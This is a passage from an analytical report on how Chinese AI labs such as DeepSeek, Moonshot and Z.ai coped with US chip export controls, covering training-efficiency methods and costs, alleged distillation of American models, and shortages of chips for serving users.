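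That is a saving of 98 per cent. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives up to 93.3 per cent, probably because it compares V3 with a leaner design that many labs already used. The saving is mostly in serving users, because pre-training, when a model learns from existing text, doesn't need the cache. The H800 reads memory as fast as the H100, so the method doesn't make up for anything Nvidia removed to make the H800.

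DeepSeek sped up V3's training by doing most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers labs normally used for large models. An H800 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and they take up half the memory, but they cover a narrow range. If one number in a large table is a million times bigger than the others, scaling the table to fit it rounds all the others to zero. DeepSeek therefore scales small groups of 128 numbers, or blocks of 128 by 128, separately, so that an outlier affects only its own group or block.

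DeepSeek also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. To reduce these errors, its engineers regularly move the running totals to a more precise part of the chip. In trials of about a trillion tokens, the 8-bit models' prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit models' error. Parts of V3, including attention, still use numbers with more bits, so the overall speed-up is less than double. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as an H800, so an American lab would gain as much from the method.

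The last of these methods is multi-token prediction. During training, a small extra module predicts the token after next, so the model learns more from each piece of text. DeepSeek trained its 229-billion-parameter test model on 540 billion tokens with and without the module. The module raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 44.5 to 53.7 per cent but lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, from 67.5 to 66.6. The two versions used different amounts of compute. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the module slows training and that DeepSeek's test ignores the extra time.

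The benefit is clearer when the model is serving users. The extra module drafts the second token, and the main model checks it on its next pass. DeepSeek found that the main model accepted 85 to 90 per cent of the drafts, which lets V3 generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

### Working around the H800's slower links

The H800's slower links between chips especially hurt mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek spreads each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data has to travel to its chosen experts and back in every layer. DeepSeek calculated that this communication would take about as long as the arithmetic, so chips that alternated between the two would compute only about half the time.

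DeepSeek's main solution was a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds two streams of text through the chips from opposite ends, so that the chips can compute on one stream while the data for the other is moving. DeepSeek also limited each token to at most four servers. The data crosses the slow network to each server once, then spreads over the faster links inside it. It also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or 15 per cent, for communication instead of model arithmetic.

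Most of this would have been useful on H100s as well. The slowest connection is the network between servers, which DeepSeek puts at 50 gigabytes a second, while links inside a server reach 160 in practice. The October 2022 rule targeted the chip's own links, so an H100 cluster with the same network would have had the same bottleneck. DeepSeek also calculated that the H800's links could deliver an average of 3.2 experts' worth of data per server without slowing training, or 13 across four servers. V3 uses only eight, so even the slower links had unused capacity.

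The clearest direct response to the restriction was DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism in training. This method splits a single calculation over several chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek explains that the H800's links made it inefficient. DeepSeek also gave each server eight fast network cards to make up for the slower links inside.

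Even after all this work, V3's chips ran far below their peak. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, or 17 per cent of the H800's 8-bit peak. The true figure is a little higher because this estimate leaves out some attention work. Reading memory, moving data and waiting for other chips account for much of the gap.

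### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's most quoted number, $5.576 million, is the price of renting 2,788,000 chip-hours at an assumed $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2,664,000 of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer inputs took 119,000, and the final stage of training took 5,000. Pre-training takes 54 days on 2,048 chips.

DeepSeek states that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Its report gives enough detail to estimate a small part of what is excluded. DeepSeek trained eight smaller models to test the balancing method and multi-token prediction. By the six-operations rule, together they took about 11 per cent as much compute as V3 itself. The 8-bit trials would raise that to nearly a fifth if each ran for the full trillion tokens alongside a matching 16-bit model. Nobody outside the company knows how many other ideas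 it tried and dropped. V3's own run never had to restart from an earlier version, but any attempt abandoned before it would also be excluded.

The figure also leaves out salaries, data and the price of buying chips. An H200 cost about $37,000 on the Chinese mainland in late 2025, and 2,048 chips at that price would cost $76 million. The only fair comparison for DeepSeek's total is the rental price of an American model's final training run, which American labs rarely publish.

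R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released a month later, cost far less because it started from V3. DeepSeek had the model attempt each of a set of problems with checkable answers many times, then adjusted its parameters to favour the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. Unlike a common alternative, this method doesn't require training a second model, usually just as large, to estimate how good each attempt is.

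In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, using 512 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on all 512 chips. V3 and R1 together therefore cost about $5.9 million, with the same omissions.

### From V3 to V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.4

Chinese labs have since published enough to repeat the V3 calculation for several newer models.

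| Model | Released | Active parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72 | 18 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

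DeepSeek used its efficiency gains to train one model with less compute than V3 and another with more. V4 Flash took a quarter less, yet in DeepSeek's tests its base version beat V3.2's, a later model in the V3 line, on most benchmarks. V4 Pro took three times as much as V3. At the speed of the V3 run, that would be about 7.9 million H800-hours, or $16 million at the same rental price. V4 Pro's compute is still about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model three years older. The table covers only pre-training, and reasoning models can use a lot of compute afterwards.

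V4's biggest change is in how it handles long inputs. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so reading a text twice as long takes about four times the work. V4 compresses its cache of earlier tokens and reads only part of it. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), V4 Flash has 41 attention layers. In 21, the model uses a quick calculation to find the 512 most relevant entries and reads only those. In the other 20, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, about 7,800 for a million-token input. All the layers also process the most recent tokens in full.

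DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, after a million-token input, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations and 10 per cent of the cache that V3.2 needs to produce a token. The gain is much smaller on short inputs. DeepSeek also redesigned how it spreads work over its chips, so V4 no longer has V3's limit of four servers per token. The company says V4 Pro's reasoning scores suggest it is three to six months behind the best American models, while CAISI estimates eight months.

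Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses DeepSeek's latent attention. Moonshot's own contribution is to the optimizer, the rule that sets how far each parameter moves after each training step. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a version of Muon, a new optimizer, with a safeguard against the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a training run. In earlier experiments, Moonshot had found that Muon trained clearly better models than AdamW, the usual choice, with the same compute and data. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for V4.

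Moonshot claimed in its launch post, Kimi (2026), that changes to Kimi K3's design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that efficiency here means how much the model improves for a given amount of compute, which is Moonshot's own measure and hard for outsiders to check. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of 896 experts at a time, so at least 50 billion parameters must be active, but Moonshot didn't give the exact number at launch.

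Z.ai's latest claim is even harder to assess. iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026) reports that GLM-5.4 passes its data through 28 of its layers twice, with the second pass refining the results of the first. Z.ai says this makes a model with 750 billion parameters comparable to one with two or three trillion. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November 2026, it had not published full benchmark tables or the model's weights, and no independent results were available.

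In a controlled test on a smaller model, Z.ai found a noticeable gain for about 10 per cent more training compute. Each answer also takes more computation, because the chip runs those layers twice. The method mainly saves memory space, which Chinese chipmakers are short of. Z.ai also admits that the model sometimes spends too long reasoning and checking its work.

### Did the shortage cause the savings?

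In January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that, if DeepSeek's cost figures were accurate, the chip shortage had pushed Chinese engineers to find better methods because they could not simply add more chips. American labs with plenty of chips, it argued, have little reason to use them carefully, so the controls may have sped up the progress they were meant to slow. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replied a week later that American labs also work hard on efficiency, and that a shortage of chips limits the experiments through which labs find better methods.

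The papers that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai cite, or name as forerunners, show that the new methods have a more mixed history than we would expect if the shortage had produced them. In that case, most should date from after October 2022 and come from China.

| Method | What it saves | Earlier published work | What the Chinese lab added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Training and serving compute | Google, 2017 to 2021 | DeepSeek: more and smaller experts, better balancing |
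| Smaller key-value cache | Memory in serving | Google, 2019 and 2023 | DeepSeek: latent attention |
| 8-bit training | Training time and memory | Nvidia and others, from 2022 | DeepSeek: use in a very large model |
| Multi-token prediction | Time in serving, perhaps some training data | Meta, 2024 | DeepSeek: a chained version that also drafts tokens |
| Overlapping schedules | Waiting time in training | Researchers in Zurich and Singapore, 2021 and 2023 | DeepSeek: DualPipe |
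| Muon optimizer | Training compute | Keller Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | Moonshot: a stable version for a trillion-parameter model |
| Running layers twice | Memory for parameters | Google, 2018 | Z.ai: adapting a model after training |

Researchers outside China had published the basic idea behind five of the seven techniques before the controls began. Multi-token prediction came later from Meta, and Muon from a researcher in the United States. Chinese labs often improved on these ideas substantially, as with latent attention. But only the overlapping schedules have much to do with the H800's weakness, and DeepSeek would have needed something similar on H100s.

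The shortage may have affected which ideas labs took up, even if it didn't produce them. Meta, which had far more chips than DeepSeek, trained its largest 2024 model, Llama 3.1 405B, as a dense model. Llama has 11 times as many active parameters as V3 and did worse on most of DeepSeek's tests. That fits Brookings' account. But Google had plenty of computing power when it did the early work on mixtures of experts, and Alibaba, under the same US rules as DeepSeek, made Qwen2.5-72B dense. Alibaba had more chips than DeepSeek, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules either.

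Outsiders can't easily tell whether American labs had already matched DeepSeek's savings, because those labs publish so little. When DeepSeek compared V3 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it had to leave the American models' designs and sizes blank. RAND points out that American companies may have made similar discoveries and kept them private.

According to RAND, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months over the previous 12 years, mostly before the controls. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of roughly 6.2 in the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3. GPT-4's training compute was 6.1 times V3's.

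The data are too rough to support so close a match. V3 is better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek's real saving was larger than the ratio suggests. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 months before releasing it, so the trend would also predict a larger saving. And the GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate. Still, V3 looks more like a good result on an existing trend than a break from that trend caused by the controls.

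RAND also argues that if less computing power led to better research, small startups would lead the field instead of companies that had spent more than $500 million on chips. That is a weak reply to Brookings, which needs to show only that a moderate shortage helps. The point about experiments is stronger, because the tests DeepSeek chose to publish took up to a fifth as much compute as V3, and a lab with few chips has to choose between such tests and a larger final model. DeepSeek was better off than most, since it had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls.

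Moonshot shows small signs of the same constraint. It ran one of Kimi K3's launch benchmarks on H20s instead of the standard H100s and recalibrated parts of another to suit the H20. According to RAND, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint.

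## Copying and learning from stronger models

Most of the methods DeepSeek and Moonshot used to save computing power first appeared in other researchers' papers. Chinese labs can also learn from American models by seeing what they can do and by training on their answers. If training on those answers helps as much as some American companies and officials believe, then American labs' computing power helped keep Chinese labs only a short way behind.

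### Why it costs less to come second

AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments to find out which ideas work, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and a follower can skip some of these once a rival has shown what is possible. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses, very roughly, that o1 took ten times as much.

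A small academic team had similarly come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's model, RoseTTAFold, scored 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90, and took about half as much computing power to train.

Matching older capabilities takes even less compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach a modest level of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers, although progress at the frontier came mainly from using more compute.

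A follower still has to do its own research and training. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they clearly can't learn everything they need from American releases. If a final run takes three months, a lab that fully understood a new American model on its release day would still be about three months behind. Some of that delay would remain even if the lab had plenty of chips.

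Leaderboard data give some reason to doubt that skills spread quickly between rivals. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) predicts how good a developer's new model will be at a skill from its previous model and the best rival model:

new = 0.363 × previous − 0.078 × best rival + constants for the developer and the quarter

If developers learned quickly from stronger rivals, the rival's coefficient should be positive. The estimate is close to zero, with a standard error of 0.116, so the true value could plausibly lie between −0.31 and 0.15. But the constant for each quarter absorbs anything that all developers learned at the same time, which may include much of what they learned from a famous new model.

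### How distillation works

To distil a model, a lab writes prompts, collects the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In the original, stricter sense, the lab's model also learns from the probabilities the stronger model assigned to every possible next token. Companies selling access to their models don't normally reveal these probabilities. Labs often distil their own large models into smaller ones, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the practice as common among this year's leading models. The dispute is about training on a competitor's answers without permission.

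Distillation helps most in supervised fine-tuning, the stage just after pre-training when a model learns to imitate good worked answers. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that the data for this stage have typically been around a million prompts with high-quality answers. He thinks distillation is especially useful when a lab moves into a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

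The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its successes, as R1 did. The attempts have to be the model's own, and generating them takes most of the computing power in this stage. A lab can get a better starting point from a stronger model, but it still needs chips to generate the attempts. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that stronger models can also clean training data and grade the weaker model's attempts, though Lambert doubts that the grading helps much.

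### What American companies allege

In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, an OpenAI spokesperson said that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to distil American models, but didn't name DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. In a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek directly of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, TechInformed reports.

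Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. It counts exchanges, each consisting of a request to its Claude models and the response. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
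|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none reported | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none reported | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given | |
| Total | 16.6 million | 190 million | |

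The widely quoted "nearly 200 million" comes from the September total. The two columns cover such different periods that they can't show how fast the practice grew. In June, Anthropic had also accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Some of those may be included in the 151 million.

### Denials and conflicts of interest

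Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the American accusations as lacking evidence and pointed out how soon Chinese models follow American ones. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

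The ministry's point about timing is weak. Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to help train Kimi K3, as Lambert argues, but Moonshot could have trained on answers from older Claude and GPT models. Moonshot's own explanation could be true but incomplete. The company's launch post credited changes to K3's architecture, data and training, and a better architecture doesn't rule out distilled answers in the training data.

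Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese labs they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind Anthropic's counts. Anthropic also supports the chip controls. In February it argued that people were wrong to see rapid Chinese progress as evidence that the controls had failed, because much of that progress depended on American models. This explanation suits Anthropic's interests, but it may still be true.

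Some accusations come from people who don't sell AI models. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically extracted data from American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American AI companies. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation.

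In July, the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI has since linked an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning partly to people associated with Moonshot, VOA reports.

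### How much 190 million exchanges are worth

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The 16 million exchanges reported in February would therefore total between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had about 20 billion, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. Under the same assumption, the September total would be 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens, roughly 100 to 240 times the Olmo 3 data and far more than a lab would normally use to fine-tune one model.

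Not every exchange is a training example, however. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Anthropic also says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. That would also have saved Moonshot some of the computing power it uses to serve customers. A model working on a long programming task may also need many exchanges to produce one finished example.

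Small numbers of exchanges can matter too. In February, Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At 25,000 tokens each, they would come to 3.75 billion tokens, and DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to distill R1 into smaller models. But DeepSeek chose those 4 billion carefully, whereas it used some of the 150,000 exchanges to grade answers or rewrite replies to politically sensitive questions.

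Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek account for 98 per cent of the exchanges in the September total, all of them dating from May to July 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 came out in April, so none of those exchanges helped train them. A lot of earlier distillation may have gone undetected, but the amount is unknown.

### Measuring the gain

To measure how much distillation contributed to a Chinese model, researchers would have to train it twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that nobody outside the lab has the starting model or the data, and that running the experiment on a leading model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models are closer to American ones on software tests than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because software skills are easier to distil or because Chinese labs concentrated on them.

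The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used answers from its own R1 model to train several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compared the results.

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
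| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. That difference is a reason not to generalize from either result. DeepSeek also had R1's full reasoning to train on, whereas American companies hide most of their models' reasoning.

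Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements also contributed, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. Overall, it guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power by several times but doesn't close it. For comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

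CNAS argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to use distillation if it weren't worth the trouble. That shows distillation is worthwhile, but not how much it helps. Lambert notes that a lab with money but too few chips can buy answers from a stronger model as a substitute for computing power, so distillation could be worthwhile even if each answer helped only a little.

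Sceptics think distillation is becoming less important. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls it helpful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert expects its share of the gains to shrink as reinforcement learning grows. A commentator quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that, if collecting answers were enough, everyone could easily catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its output. Western labs do train on the output of Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5's output in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Yet in late November a Kimi model was still the strongest open-weight model.

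### What happened when American companies tightened access

In January 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, predicted that American companies would act against distillation within months and that this would "definitely slow down some of these copycat models", Fortune (2025) reported. More than a year later, OpenAI's memo suggested that its own efforts had not stopped the practice, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

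In November 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their defenses against distillation, there were signs that these were slowing Chinese labs. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed the defenses. Before the new chip rule threatened a longer delay, Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, so the delay attributable to the defenses, perhaps along with other problems, was about a month or two. Another source said the defenses had also slowed Moonshot, which had switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models.

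These accounts are anonymous, each claim about the defenses comes from one person, and neither account includes a figure for the delay. They still make it likely that distillation contributes something. But if Z.ai could still expect to release a flagship model only weeks late, it wasn't relying on distillation for most of its progress. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly affect post-training and intermediate releases in the near term, while limits on computing power would hit the large pre-training runs. Interconnected predicts a temporary setback if distillation ends, worst for the independent labs and milder for big technology companies with their own data.

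### Help from the comparison group

The export controls are not a clean natural experiment, because models from the comparison group, the American labs, help the Chinese labs. Suppose a Chinese lab is seven months behind, and learning from American models saves it three months. With the same chips but no American models to learn from, it would be ten months behind. The three months is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one.

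Chinese labs would copy American models even if they could buy all the chips they wanted, but a well-supplied lab would probably be closer to the frontier and have less to learn from others. Copying therefore helps a lab more when it is short of chips, which hides part of the shortage's effect. The measured lag understates how much scarcity would slow a lab working alone. It understates even more how much a worldwide shortage of computing power would slow progress, because no lab would have a well-supplied leader to learn from.

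If American labs improve their models by reading DeepSeek's papers or training on Chinese output, the frontier moves faster and Chinese labs look further behind. Epoch AI thinks published methods help both sides. But distillation helps the weaker lab more, so learning in both directions probably still shortens the lag overall.

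## The shortage of chips for serving users

A Chinese lab can use American models' answers to help train a good model, but serving that model to millions of people takes chips with fast memory, and more of them as usage grows. Since mid-2025, several Chinese labs have released strong models and then struggled to serve everyone who wanted to use them.

### Demand after training ends

Once DeepSeek had finished training V3, it could use the chips for something else, but serving users has no end date. Every new user also adds load, as the analyst Bajarin (2026) points out in *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

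China's daily token use rose about 1,400-fold, from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*). Processing a token for a user takes a third of the arithmetic of training on it. If a model of V3's size had processed all 140 trillion tokens, the arithmetic would have equalled about three V3 pre-training runs every day. The real figure is much lower, because many requests go to smaller models and chips can reuse their working data for text they have already read. But even if nine-tenths of the tokens needed no computation, serving the rest would take as much arithmetic as a V3 pre-training run about every three days.

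New users account for only part of the growth. In estimating China's computing needs, ChinaTalk assumed that a casual user consumes about 1,000 tokens a day. Reasoning models use more because they write out long working before they answer. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, processes the record of its work again at each step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens to that record, the agent processes about 2.5 million tokens, about as many as the casual user consumes in seven years.

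As recently as 2024, China had more chips than it was using. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, many companies had stopped training new models, and usage was still too small to take up the idle capacity. ChinaTalk expected the surplus to end in mid-2025.

### Why the H20 is good at serving

A chip's top speed in writing an answer for one user follows the same rule as in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model:

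tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of active parameters read per token

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, a chip must read 22 gigabytes from memory per token, which limits an H100 to 152 tokens a second and an H20 to 182. Counts of China's chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) compare only arithmetic speed, so the H20s that make up one H100e have about eight times the memory speed of an H100.

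Companies serve many users at once, so a fairer test is a group of chips with its memory full. Suppose four chips hold the whole Qwen model, and the rest of their memory holds users' conversations at 1 gigabyte each (about 14,000 tokens in DeepSeek V3's compressed format). With so many users, generating one more token for each of them requires nearly all the model's experts, so the chips read almost their entire memory.

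| | Four H100s | Four H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 4 H100e | 0.6 H100e |
| Total memory | 320 GB | 384 GB |
| Conversations that fit beside the model | 85 | 149 |
| Time to read the whole memory | 24 milliseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for all users | 3,600 | 6,200 |

These figures are upper limits, because real chips run below their peak speeds and lose time exchanging data. The result also depends on the length of the conversations. If they were a tenth as long, many more would fit in memory at once, the H20s would be limited by their arithmetic speed, and the H100s would be about a third faster.

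The H20 is also slow at reading prompts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* divides serving into prefill, when the chip processes the prompt, and decode, when it generates the answer one token at a time. In prefill the chip processes the whole prompt together, so it reads the model's parameters from memory once for thousands of tokens, and its arithmetic speed becomes the limit. A 10,000-token prompt would take an H100 at least 0.2 seconds and an H20 at least 1.5. This delay matters for agents, which read long files, though the chip can skip text it has already processed. DeepSeek charges a thirtieth of its normal input price for such text.

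Measured by memory speed, the H20s that Chinese companies bought equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their rating in H100e. According to ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, Chinese technology companies had neglected the chip but rushed to buy it for serving users after DeepSeek's models became popular, with Tencent ordering 100,000 to 200,000.

The April 2025 licence requirement therefore cut off the main supply of new serving chips just as demand was growing. In July, the Indian newspaper Mint argued that serving had become the bottleneck for Chinese AI, because the best-funded labs were still starting training runs comparable in size to Western ones. When Washington promised to allow H20 sales to China again, Mint wrote that the industry could start 2026 much less constrained. But Nvidia sold few H20s under the new licences, so the reversal did little to ease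 the shortage.

### Slow answers, closed subscriptions and higher prices

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and acknowledged on X a few days later that the model was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW". Mint relayed a report that DeepSeek had delayed its next model to avoid similar trouble. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips is another explanation for the delay, and both may have contributed. Alibaba could serve users more easily because it had its own cloud and its new Qwen model was about a quarter the size of K2.

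Z.ai had the same problem in February 2026 with GLM-5. It apologized to customers because traffic had exceeded its forecasts and it had not added capacity fast enough, as 聯合新聞網's *陸AI大模型智譜就GLM Coding Plan出問題致歉 並推補償方案* reports. Subscribers to the most expensive programming plan got the model first. Those on the middle plan could use it but might face limits at busy times, and those on the cheapest plan had to wait until after the Spring Festival holiday. Z.ai raised the plans' prices by 30 per cent in China and more than doubled them abroad, and the new plans still sold out.

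Z.ai kept limiting the number of subscribers until 31 July, when it reopened sales after expanding its data centers (吕, 2026, *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*). TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reports that Z.ai was adding more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Domestic chips seem to have eased its shortage, but the price of the middle plan rose from 149 to 538 yuan a month (about $80).

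Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions on 19 July 2026, within days of launching Kimi K3. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*, report that requests over 48 hours came close to the company's capacity, and that it paused sales to protect existing customers. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* adds that Moonshot split its subscription in two, one for programming and one for everything else, to spread the load more evenly.

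A popular launch can also overwhelm a company with plenty of chips, so one pause is weak evidence about the effect of export controls. Z.ai's limits are better evidence because they lasted more than five months.

DeepSeek's price rises are harder to interpret. In May 2026 the company made a 75 per cent discount on V4 Pro permanent and linked further cuts to the arrival of Huawei's Ascend 950 systems later in the year (*Цены на DeepSeek резко выросли. Рост достиг 1100%*, 2026). By the end of June it was planning a surcharge for busy hours (Jiang, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, 2026). On 17 August it raised all its V4 prices.

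| V4 Pro, yuan per million tokens | Before 17 August | Off-peak | Peak (9 to 12 and 2 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the system has already processed | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| New input | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Output | 6 | 13.5 | 27 |

DeepSeek said its price increase was meant to "allocate resources more reasonably", according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. A chip shortage limited to office hours would explain a higher peak price, but DeepSeek also more than doubled its off-peak output price, so either it was short of chips around the clock or it also wanted more money. It was raising funds and preparing to list its shares, according to Investor.bg's *DeepSeek планира значително увеличение на цените за AI моделите си*. In Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*, an analyst suggests that DeepSeek no longer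 needs very low prices to attract customers.

American companies were cutting some of their prices at the same time. During peak hours, DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model now costs $1.32 per million output tokens, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $1.20. A chip shortage probably explains the gap between peak and off-peak prices, but the overall price increase could be mostly for commercial reasons.

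### A tenth of the revenue

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The figures for each firm come from 张's summary of the report, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Rhodium Group, a research firm, published a similar estimate in September.

| Company | Annualized revenue, Epoch AI ($ billion) | Annualized revenue, Rhodium ($ billion) |
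|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Six Chinese firms | 11 | 10.3 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 105 | 105 |

The two estimates rely on so many of the same numbers that their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover selling access to models, so they leave out the advertising and other cloud business that AI brings in.

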